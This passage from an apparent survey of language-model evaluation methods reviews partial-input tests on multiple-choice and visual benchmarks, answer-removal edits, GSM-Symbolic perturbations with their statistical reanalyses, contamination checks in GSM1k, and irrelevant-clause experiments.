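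A model could also search through small worlds until it found a countermodel. This would be a legitimate method and, unlike a table of syllogisms, would work for any argument of the same general kind, whatever the words meant. Rabern and colleagues tested only o3's outputs, so they leave open how it finds its answers. Their problems are also limited to a part of logic in which no statement needs more than two variables. A countermodel can only prove that an argument is invalid, so a test of whether a model can show why a valid argument is valid has to ask for a proof.

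## Multiple-choice questions answered without the question

A partial-input test works on existing items, whereas the syllogism experiments needed specially written ones in which plausibility and validity conflict. The experimenter withholds a part of each item that a test-taker should need, such as the question, and checks whether accuracy stays above chance.

The test became well known through work on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Two 2018 papers, one by Adam Poliak and colleagues and the other by Suchin Gururangan and colleagues, described models trained on only the second sentence, called the hypothesis. These models had no first sentence to infer from, but they could still beat chance because some labels could be guessed from the wording of the hypothesis.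 For example, if people writing contradictions tend to use "nobody" or "not", a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees those words.

### Choosing from the options alone

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, showed models the options from multiple-choice items without the question. They took 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks: ARC, on school science (unrelated to the grid puzzles of the same name); MMLU, on 57 subjects such as history and law; and SuperGPQA, on 285 graduate subjects. Twelve models answered the items with and without the question, sometimes immediately and sometimes after reasoning step by step. The researchers prompted them to use "any strategy necessary".

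All 12 models beat chance from the answer options alone, without the question. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%. After the usual correction for guessing, this means it could identify the answer to about 41% of the items from the options. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy on full items in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but on the options alone in only 15. GPT-5 Mini also gained little from longer reasoning, so models seem to find most of the useful information in the options quickly.

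Balepur and colleagues classified 180 reasoning traces on ARC from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model to learn how the models chose answers without seeing the question. In some traces, the model recalled a fact that made one option true by itself, or ruled out false options, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass. In others, it looked for patterns among the options or tried to guess the hidden question. In some, it used superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

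In one trace, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model considered that the question might be about metals, but judged renewable resources, a common school topic, more likely and chose trees. This is a reasonable inference from incomplete evidence, and it requires knowing which resources are renewable.

On ARC, among attempts that guessed at the hidden question, the guess matched the original in 83% of the attempts that chose the correct option and 9% of those that chose a wrong one. The figures for MMLU were 77% and 13%. A large gap is expected, because a model normally guesses a question that its chosen option answers. If it chooses aluminium when the correct answer is trees, it will guess something like "which of these is a metal?", which cannot match the original. A failed attempt could match only if the model guessed the right question and then answered it wrongly.

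The 83% figure is more informative, but a model that chose trees for another reason would also have few sensible questions to suggest. Some models may have memorized the items during training, although none of their guesses matched the original wording exactly. The classification also assumes that the traces describe how the models chose their answers, which would have to be tested separately.

Superficial cues didn't work especially well. On ARC, traces that used one had about half the odds of ending in a correct answer, and on MMLU no strategy clearly predicted success. But a cue can determine the answer to a particular question. One ARC question is which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The answer is the car engine, because it burns fuel. Given only the options, Gemini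 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only object that didn't belong in a kitchen.

Balepur and colleagues then replaced the car engine with a gas stove. A stove also burns fuel, so the question still required the same chemistry. But the model now chose the glass bottle as the odd one out, because the other objects had to do with heating or preserving. Knowing chemistry and looking for the odd one out lead to the same answer in the original item but to different answers in the edited one, as logic and belief do in the syllogisms with believable but invalid conclusions.

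### Whether it is a flaw in the benchmark

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, treat a model's success at answering without the question as a flaw in the multiple-choice format. They argue that the format tests whether a model can tell a correct answer from incorrect ones, which can be much easier than producing the answer. To measure the difference, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, and tested it on new items from the same benchmark.

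| Benchmark | Chance | Options only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (popular misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 25% | 87% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU with ten options) | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images, with the images also hidden) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro has more answer options per question than MMLU, which was meant to make the test harder. But without seeing the questions, the trained model identified 34% of MMLU-Pro's answers after correction for guessing, compared with 19% for MMLU. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the added wrong options, and the trained model may have learned to recognise their style.

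Balepur and colleagues argue that success with the options alone can depend on the knowledge an item is meant to test. For example, a model that infers from the options that the question is about renewable resources still has to answer it. This is a good defence of items that test knowledge, but it is weaker for calculations whose figures appear only in the question, because recognising the topic doesn't reveal those figures.

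*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a tool for checking benchmarks, accounts for the possibility that a model infers the missing question from the options. Three strong models choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the question. The tool reports a shortcut only if they choose the correct answer and the guessed question differs in meaning from the real one. On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of items correctly without the question, but only 6% had shortcuts by this stricter definition.

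The 6% is probably too low. The models guess the question after choosing an answer, so they can choose by a superficial cue and then produce a question that fits. TruthfulQA makes this easy because its options often restate the question. If the options are that watermelon seeds grow in your stomach or that they pass through your digestive system, anyone can tell what the question was, even without knowing the answer. A model that guesses the question correctly could have used it to choose the answer, but it may have used a superficial cue instead.

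The two sides also disagree about the remedy. Chandak and colleagues want to replace multiple choice with free-form answers, while Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber want to improve it with methods from educational testing (*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, 2025).

### What a partial-input score can establish

A model that can find the answer without the question may still use the question when it has it. Srikanth and Rudinger argued in 2022 that natural language inference models can ignore context but don't. On ARC and MMLU, models score much higher with the question than with the options alone, so the options cannot explain the whole score. When Balepur and colleagues examined traces for the same items with the question included, superficial cues usually appeared after the model had solved the problem. In a trace for a question about a turtle's speed,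 for example, the cue was that some options were too fast to be plausible.

The *BenchMarker* results also suggest that models don't rely on shortcuts when they can see the question. If they did, they should score higher on items with shortcuts, but across 12 benchmarks, ten models averaged 73% on those items and 77% on the others. Removing the shortcut items didn't change the models' ranking. This evidence is indirect, since items whose questions are hard to guess may also be harder to answer.

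On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with and without the question when they answered immediately, so cues in the options could account for most of their scores. The gap was wider when they reasoned before answering, which suggests that they then made more use of the question.

Chance-level performance on the options alone also doesn't show that an item is sound. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, selected partly to make the items harder to answer without the question. Models that were only prompted did score lower on it than on HellaSwag when they saw just the options. But a small model that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options reached 93% on GoldenSwag, higher than its score on HellaSwag. On MMLU-Pro, the same model scored 23% when prompted and 41% after training.

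A low score shows only that one particular model failed to find a cue. The best possible accuracy at telling apart two equally likely kinds of input is

½(1 + TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds look identical and 1 if they never overlap. In a two-option test, the two kinds of input are pairs with the correct answer first and pairs with it second. An accuracy of 83% on TruthfulQA v2 therefore means that TV is at least 0.66. An accuracy of 50% would put no useful limit on it, because a better model might still find a difference.

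Chance accuracy is also an average over many items, so some items can still have shortcuts. If the odd one out is the correct answer in exactly a quarter of four-option items, a model that always chooses it will score 25%, even though the shortcut works on that quarter of the items. Showing that an individual item has no shortcut would require ruling out every cue that points to its answer.

### Taking the options away

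The simplest way to stop a model from using the options is to hide them. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) compared how accurately 27 models answered questions from 15 benchmarks when they could see the options while reasoning and when they saw only the question.

Raman and colleagues allow for lucky guesses in the same way as the correction for guessing, and call any further gain from seeing the options "exploitation". If a model scores 60% on free-form questions, guessing among four options on the questions it can't answer should raise its score to 70%. If it scores 90% with the options, its exploitation is 20 percentage points.

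Models with more than about 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options, well above what guessing would add. Picking the option closest to a slightly wrong answer explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. OpenAI's o3 scored 77% without options, so it had less room to gain.

Part of the gap may come from grading. A program compared the free-form answers with the reference and could have missed correct answers written in an unexpected form. The options can also help legitimately. A model can solve an equation by substituting each option until one works. This proves the answer is right, but the item then tests checking a solution instead of finding one.

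Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice remained a good guide to free-form performance if models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. Making the wrong options harder didn't reliably help. The 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading about the mistake it made.

Chandak and colleagues address the grading problem with answer matching, in which one model answers the question without options and another compares its answer with the reference. They tested the method on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions whose answers a program can check. They measured agreement with the correct grades by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Answer matching scored 0.97 even with a matcher of 1.7 billion parameters, while multiple choice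 scored 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model got credit on multiple choice for a problem it couldn't solve without the options.

On free-form questions from GPQA-Diamond, the 2025 models' scores fell by more than 20 points, and some models changed places in the rankings. The results cover only questions that have a single clear answer and make sense without options, which excluded more than half of the original items. A model can still get a free-form question right by recalling the answer or producing the most plausible one.

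Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, kept the options but made them harder to eliminate by giving models several questions about the same passage with all the options in one list. With five four-option questions, the chance of guessing every answer correctly is about one in 1.9 million, compared with one in 1,024 when the questions are separate. A model that recognises the correct answers should lose no accuracy, so the fall in accuracy measures how much a model had gained by eliminating the few options written for each question.

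On QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, scores fell by 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model in the study, and by 24 points for Qwen2.5-7B. When the extra options came from unrelated passages, every text model did at least as well as on separate questions, so the longer list itself did not cause the drop. The models had to answer with little or no reasoning, and the results may differ with more.

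### Taking the right answer away

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers". A model that had memorised the original answer, or associated it with words in the question, could no longer select it and would have to reject the other options to answer correctly. On MMLU in English, accuracy fell from 89% to 65% for o3-mini, from 84% to 58% for GPT-4o and from 86% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now old models.

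Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpreted the drops in scores as a sign that models relied on memory. But a model could also lose points because it had learned that "none of the others" is rarely correct in exams. Scores could also be too high, because "none of the others" was correct in every edited question and a model that always chose it would have scored 100%.

Raman and colleagues avoided this by making "none" correct in only a quarter of four-option questions. When they hid the question, reasoning models chose "none" 56% of the time, apparently because they treated the prompt as a trick. When they showed the question, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 usually identified the correct answer if it was listed, choosing "none" in only 6% of those cases. But it often failed to detect that the correct answer was missing, choosing "none" in only 58% of those cases.

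Newer models still sometimes choose an option when none is correct, even on problems they can solve. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. They told models to abstain if no option was valid and set a penalty for wrong choices. On questions that each model had answered correctly every time in their original form, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%.

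A model that had worked out the answer should have identified it as missing, so some of the original successes may have depended on the options. But a model might also solve the problem and then pick the closest option, as if the list had to contain the answer. A few of the remaining options may also have been right. According to *BenchMarker*, one MMLU-Pro question about the change in an element's atomic number marks "zero" as correct and "does not change" as wrong. Kim and Jung filtered out such ambiguous items but could not be sure they had caught them all.

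The results also depended on the instructions. When told that there might be no valid option, GPT-5 Mini chose a wrong option on 12.8% of the edited versions of questions it had consistently solved, compared with 23.5% when told only about the penalty. Every edited question called for abstention, so a model could again do well just by being cautious.

Eltahir and colleagues tested whether models decline questions too often by removing two of the five correct answers from each group of QuALITY questions, leaving those two questions unanswerable. When "none of these" was listed as an option, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly answered 10% of the unanswerable questions and declined 18% of the answerable ones. Qwen3-8B answered 46% of the unanswerable questions with that option listed, but almost all of them when "none" appeared only in the instructions for the pooled list. Some failures to reject the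 options therefore come from difficulty using the answer format.

A model's confidence is not a reliable warning either. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found that six models answering questions about videos remained almost as confident in their choices after the correct option was removed, and gave "none of the above" very little probability.

### Taking the image away

The obvious partial-input test for questions about pictures is to remove the picture. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two Gemini Pro models on six visual benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. They often described the missing pictures in detail and based their answers on those descriptions.

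These percentages are ratios of raw accuracies, so they include lucky guesses. A model that scores 80% on a four-option test with images would keep 31% of that accuracy by guessing at random. Any further accuracy without the images must come from the text, general knowledge or memory of the benchmark. The prompt also affected accuracy, and GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it there was no image and asked it to guess. A benchmark designer who used only that prompt would underestimate how many questions models can answer without the images.

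Asadi and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter text model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. The model beat the leading multimodal models and the average radiologist on held-out questions. This is strong evidence that ReXVQA's text contains cues to its answers, but it doesn't show that the leading models use those cues when they have the X-ray.

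Training can also help show whether a model is answering from general knowledge or from patterns in a benchmark's questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) trained text-only models on part of a benchmark and tested them on the rest. On VSI-Bench, which builds its questions from templates, training raised the accuracy of a model that couldn't see the images by 17.9 points. On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, training helped little, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. MMMU's questions may be answerable from general knowledge but share no pattern that a model can learn from other questions.

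*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that models without images sometimes scored well by giving the same answer every time, because that answer was often correct. In other tests, the text accounts for only a minority of the score. On the video and sound questions in *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), models with only the text scored 16 points above chance on average, compared with roughly 45 to 55 points when they also had the video and sound. With only the answer options, they scored 30%, compared with 25% for guessing.

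A benchmark can also be built so that models rarely answer correctly without seeing the images or videos it asks about. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 522 free-form questions about what people infer from an image or video, such as whether a car would fit between two others. They rejected most of their drafts, including those that depended only on sharp eyesight. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. It answered only four questions correctly on all three blind attempts. Most of its correct blind answers were to questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and invented details to support it.

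## GSM-Symbolic: the same arithmetic problem with new names and numbers

An experimenter can also rewrite an item instead of hiding part of it. A perturbation is a controlled edit for which the experimenter knows in advance how the answer should be affected. The best-known test of this kind starts from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one problem, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, bringing the total to 62 toys, and the problem asks how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

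*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turns problems like this into templates. In the toy problem's template, placeholders replace the people and the numbers. If there are x blocks, y animals, z rings and T toys in total, the answer is T − (x + y + z). A program fills the placeholders from lists of names and ranges of numbers, subject to conditions that keep the answer sensible. It might produce a problem about Omar, who has 64 blocks, 23 animals and 41 rings, and 250 toys after buying the balls, so the answer is 122.

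Someone who solved Sophie's problem by working out what to add and subtract should also solve Omar's, apart from the odd slip in arithmetic, but someone who remembered that the answer was 14 would get Omar's wrong. So if a model does clearly worse on the new versions than on the originals, some of its answers to the originals may have come from memory.

### Twenty-five models in October 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 problems at random from GSM8K's test set and generated 50 versions of each, making 50 tests of 100 questions. They tried 25 models, 21 with open weights and four from OpenAI, and put eight worked examples in every prompt. All these models are now old, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

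A model's score varied across the 50 sets of versions, with a gap between best and worst of more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. In the paper's full results, 22 of the 25 models scored higher on the 100 original problems than their average on the new versions, although for some the difference was tiny.

| Model | Originals | New versions (average) |
|---|---|---|
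| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% |

To see which edits mattered, the researchers also changed only the names or only the numbers. Changing the names caused some variation in scores but left the average close to the original, while changing the numbers lowered the average and increased the variation.

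GSM-Symbolic also makes some problems longer by adding clauses. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A harder version lowers the rate again after 25 minutes, and the hardest adds a 25% discount on bills over $10. Gemma2-9B-it's average accuracy fell from 79% to 68% with one extra clause and to 42% with two, while o1-preview stayed above 92% throughout.

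Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised from these results, and from a test with irrelevant clauses, that the models of the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. The results on longer problems are weak evidence for this, because a model that did reason, but poorly, would also do worse on harder questions. The results with new names and numbers are better evidence, because those changes leave the required steps the same.

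### A confidence interval for 100 questions

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov reanalysed the published scores in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). They argued that many of the drops were no larger than chance would produce. A score on 100 questions is an estimate of how the model would do on questions of that kind in general, and another 100 would give a somewhat different score. If the true accuracy is p and there are n independent questions, the standard error of the score is

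√(p(1 − p)/n).

Phi-3.5-mini answered 88 of the 100 originals correctly, so the standard error of its score is √(0.88 × 0.12/100), or about 3.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 81.6% to 94.4%. Ivanova and colleagues used the Wilson interval, a refinement of this method, which gives 80.2% to 93.0%. The model's average on the new versions, 82.1%, is inside both intervals. The 5.9-point drop could therefore be the result of good luck on the 100 originals.

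When they tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. They then looked at the models together. Because a model and its chat-tuned version are hardly independent, they chose sets of seven models that were not closely related. Both sets showed some evidence of a general drop, with one-sided p-values of 0.023 and 0.039. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference.)

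The same formula explains why scores vary more on harder problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues had taken this increase as a sign that pattern-matching was becoming more difficult. The standard error is largest when accuracy is 50%, so a model's scores will vary more from test to test as its accuracy falls from 90% toward 50%, however it solves the problems.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the formula is the wrong model of a reasoner. They imagine a student who can do every grade-school problem and no high-school problem. On a test with ten of each, the student would score 50% every time, whereas the score would vary if each answer were a coin toss. They argue that an ideal reasoner who solves an original problem should always solve every renamed version of it, and one who fails the original should fail them all. Gemma2-9B did not behave this way, even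 when only the names changed.

This is a fair objection to treating questions as interchangeable, but it shows only that the model is unreliable, not that it copies remembered steps. A solver who carries out the right method correctly 95% of the time would also fail some renamed versions. Ivanova and colleagues similarly note that people make arithmetic mistakes too. But mistakes with larger numbers can't explain failures when only the names change.

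The two sides also used tests with opposite faults. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the originals as free of sampling error, which made nearly all the drops they tested look significant. Ivanova and colleagues allowed for that error but treated the originals and the new versions as unrelated sets of questions, because they had no results for individual questions. Each original has 50 versions built on the same template, and an easy template is likely to be easy in all of them, so this test can miss real drops. The effect of the shared templates is visible in Gemma2-9B-it's scores, which had a standard deviation of 3.0 points across the 50 tests, less than the 4.1 that the formula predicts for unrelated questions.

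### A regression with a difficulty for each template

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models and kept the result for every question. They analysed the results with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which for each model amounts to

log-odds of a correct answer = a + uₜ + bV.

The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The number a sets the model's general level, and uₜ is an adjustment for template t, positive if the template is easy for the model and negative if it is hard. V is 0 for an original and 1 for a new version, so b measures how much the new versions shift the odds after adjusting for each template's difficulty. "Mixed" means that the equation combines a fixed effect, b, with random effects, the uₜ, which are modeled as draws from a bell curve.

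Researchers usually report b as an odds ratio, e^b. An odds ratio of 0.5 halves the odds of a correct answer. For a template that the model gets right 80% of the time, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, which lowers its chance of success to 67%. For one it gets right half the time, the chance falls to 33%.

Długosz and colleagues used a bootstrap to measure how certain each estimate was. They drew 100 templates at random from the 100, allowing repeats, fitted the regression again, and did this 2,000 times. If b is negative in nearly all the fits, the drop probably doesn't depend on a few unusual templates. Of the 20 models, 8 did significantly worse on the new versions. But we would expect one false alarm from 20 tests at the usual 5% level, and after a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

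The lack of a significant drop in the other models is weak evidence that their scores didn't fall. Each template has 50 new versions but only one original, so the original score rests on just 100 questions, and adding more new versions wouldn't make it more precise. In the reruns, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. That consistency suggests that the drop is real, if usually small. The cause remains unclear, since anything that made these particular originals easier would affect every model in the same direction.

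The reruns also cast doubt on two of the most striking results from 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a fall of 24.4 points for Gemma-7b and a rise of 13.6 for Llama3-8b, but Długosz and colleagues found falls of 0.3 and 7.6 points, respectively. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, each model has the same average and standard deviation on the new versions as its chat-tuned counterpart, although their scores on the original questions are very different. Somebody may have copied the wrong row. Both models are among the four whose differences Ivanova and colleagues found significant.

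### Larger numbers

The toy template can't produce Sophie's problem, because it draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the number of balls from between 85 and 200, while the original values were 62 and 14. Ivanova and colleagues noticed this and used a separate addition test to estimate how often two models would get all three sums in the problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that included the original values. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's 5.9-point drop. For Llama3-8B-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. The calculation shows that larger numbers could lower accuracy, but it covers only one template, so it doesn't show how much they lowered it overall.

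Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this problem and judged that the new numbers were not much larger. In Gemma2-9B-it's written solutions, they found that 98.9% of the equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a typical solution has four equations, all four would be right 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% of the time on the new versions. So arithmetic might explain about 2 points of this model's 7.9-point drop. It explains even less of the fall on the longest problems, where 97.1% of the equations were correct. Even with ten equations, the model would get them all right about 75% of the time, far above its actual accuracy of 42%.

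Długosz and colleagues compared the numbers in all the questions and found that those in the new versions are larger overall. They measured each question's load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, so each extra digit adds about one. Sophie's problem has a load of 5.1 and Omar's 7.2. When they added this load to the regression for the eight models with significant drops, the drop was no longer significant for four of them.

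A drop may still exist after it loses statistical significance. For Gemma-2b, the p-value rose from 0.030 to 0.081, but the odds ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49. Phi-3.5-mini gives better evidence for the effect of larger numbers, since its odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59.

Asking for a computer program also takes arithmetic out of the test. The model writes a short Python function that sets up the problem, and an interpreter does the calculation. With this prompt, Phi-2 scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions, so its 20-point drop disappeared. Długosz and colleagues concluded that Phi-2 has trouble with large numbers but can reason through the problems.

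Their regression only partly supports this. Controlling for number size raised Phi-2's odds ratio only from 0.23 to 0.31. The change of format might have helped for another reason. If Phi-2 had memorized worked solutions to some of the original problems, those solutions were in words and would have been less useful for writing a program. Memorization and weak arithmetic could both have contributed to the drop.

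For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation the researchers found was patterns learned in training. Both models had significant drops only with the standard prompt, and with that prompt number size didn't significantly affect either one. When the worked examples listed the given quantities before solving the problem, Gemma-2-9b scored 72.0% on the originals and 71.2% on the new versions. This change in layout raised its score on the new versions by ten points, which would not have happened if the model could solve only problems it remembered.

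### New problems of the same kind

A researcher who suspects that models have memorised a benchmark can also write a new one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. In one problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to know what price per share would give him a $24 profit.

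The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Researchers at Scale AI matched the two sets on the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

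The largest drops were about 8 points, and models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. With sets this large, a difference of more than about 3 points is unlikely to be chance for a model that scores around 80%. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Phi-2 lost 6 points, and larger answers can't explain the drop because the researchers had matched the size of the answers across the two sets. Memory had raised Phi-2's score, but the model still solved more than half of the new problems, so memory wasn't the only source of its correct answers.

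Zhang and colleagues looked for more direct signs of memory in the probability that a model assigns to the text of GSM8K's test problems. For a problem with c characters, they calculated

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th piece of the text and p is the model's probability for it given everything before. A model that has seen a problem many times should find each next piece easy to predict. Models with higher values did tend to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two orderings were identical.

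Some models didn't fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B had one of the largest drops but assigned the test problems a fairly low probability. Its training included step-by-step feedback on synthetic data, which may have taught it the solution methods without showing it the problems. The Llemma models assigned the test problems a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, but the models did about as well on the new problems. Contamination, the presence of test items in training data, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an inflated score. Developers can also inflate a score by collecting training problems that resemble the benchmark, or by releasing whichever version of a model does best on it.

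A strong model may also be able to solve test problems even if they were in its training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had kept test problems out of the training data for that model alone. They suggested that the model had learned to solve such problems, whether or not it had been trained on them.

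Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first and promised to release it by June 2025 or once three unrelated open models scored 95% on it. The problems are now on the website Hugging Face as Scale AI's *gsm1k*, so a new model may have trained on them.

### Five small kiwis

The largest drops in accuracy in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding clauses that don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

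| Model | Originals | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 77.4% |

The largest drops were around 65 points. Sampling error can't explain drops like these, and Ivanova and colleagues found the drop significant for every model. They also considered it the most interesting result for the debate about reasoning.

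Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, for example by multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount. One of o1-preview's mistakes fits this well. The problem asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies that total $291 at today's prices, and it mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The model took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid a year earlier.

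Other clauses are easier to misread. In one problem, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60, because the donation doesn't affect the price. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. But the wording makes the donation sound like a condition, and people don't usually mention irrelevant plans when they ask a question. A solver might reasonably think the question was about the remaining items and calculate the difference correctly.

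In March 2026, other researchers reran the test on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and the older GPT-4o, and tried to separate irrelevant clauses from ones that a sensible solver might take into account. The original clauses were not public, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones for 945 problems, and accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. They then used GPT-5.5 to filter out every clause that a sensible solver might take into account, which left only 117 problems. In one of these, about a later total, the added clause was that Luis had taken three days of unpaid leave in February. One clause that was filtered out was that three of a basketball player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three. On the 117 remaining problems, the models' accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no drop.

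The filter could have made the test too easy. An irrelevant clause that one language model mistakes for relevant will probably mislead others, so GPT-5.5 may have rejected some clauses because they were misleading. A second model judge was less strict and passed 36% of the clauses, and again there was no measurable drop. This weakens the objection, but people would be better judges of what a person would find ambiguous.

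Ambiguity also doesn't explain everything that Mirzadeh and colleagues observed in 2024. They gave Llama-3-8B and Phi-3 eight worked examples in which the solution ignored an irrelevant clause. This should have made clear what the questioner wanted, but neither model improved. Both models were small, and the result may mainly reflect how poorly they learned from examples. Ivanova and colleagues pointed out that a good pattern-matcher should have picked up the pattern.

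### When there is little or no drop

Newer models can lose very little accuracy when only the names and numbers change. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 of the new versions and their originals. Its accuracy fell 1.3 points, from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the new versions.

Pairing each new version with its original gives more information than comparing the two percentages. In 977 pairs, the model got both versions right or both wrong. In 18 it solved only the original, and in 5 only the new version. If the edits made no difference, the 23 pairs with different results should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 5 would happen about 1% of the time. Comparing only the two percentages would give a p-value of about 0.08. But the 1,000 pairs come from only 100 templates, with about ten versions of each, so a few templates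 could account for most of the 18 failures. The right way to check is a regression with a term for each template.

Kutakh also had Haiku write code for an interpreter to run. The drop was 1.7 points when it wrote one program and 1.4 when it worked in stages, so arithmetic slips probably don't cause its remaining errors. Some of them may not be errors. In one problem, Pat wants to fill a 111-foot flower bed with plants that are 12 inches wide and leave 1.5 feet between them. She already has 17 plants, and more cost $6 each. Haiku answered about $162 every time, and the reference answer is $342. The reference answer allows 1.5 feet for each plant, which leaves out the width of the flowers. If the gaps run from the edge of one flower to the edge of the next, exactly 45 plants fit and Pat must spend $168. Haiku's answer was one plant short, but much closer than the reference answer. Kutakh took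 the result as a sign that the model misunderstood the problem, but noted that the problem might be ambiguous.

We would expect a drop of 1.3 points from a reliable reasoner that occasionally slips, but the drop does not prove reliable reasoning. The templates and their 5,000 versions have been public since 2024, and Kutakh notes that they may be in Haiku's training data. A developer could also generate millions of similar variants for training. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried this on a small scale, training Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause. The model then did slightly better on other problems with one extra clause but worse on problems with two.

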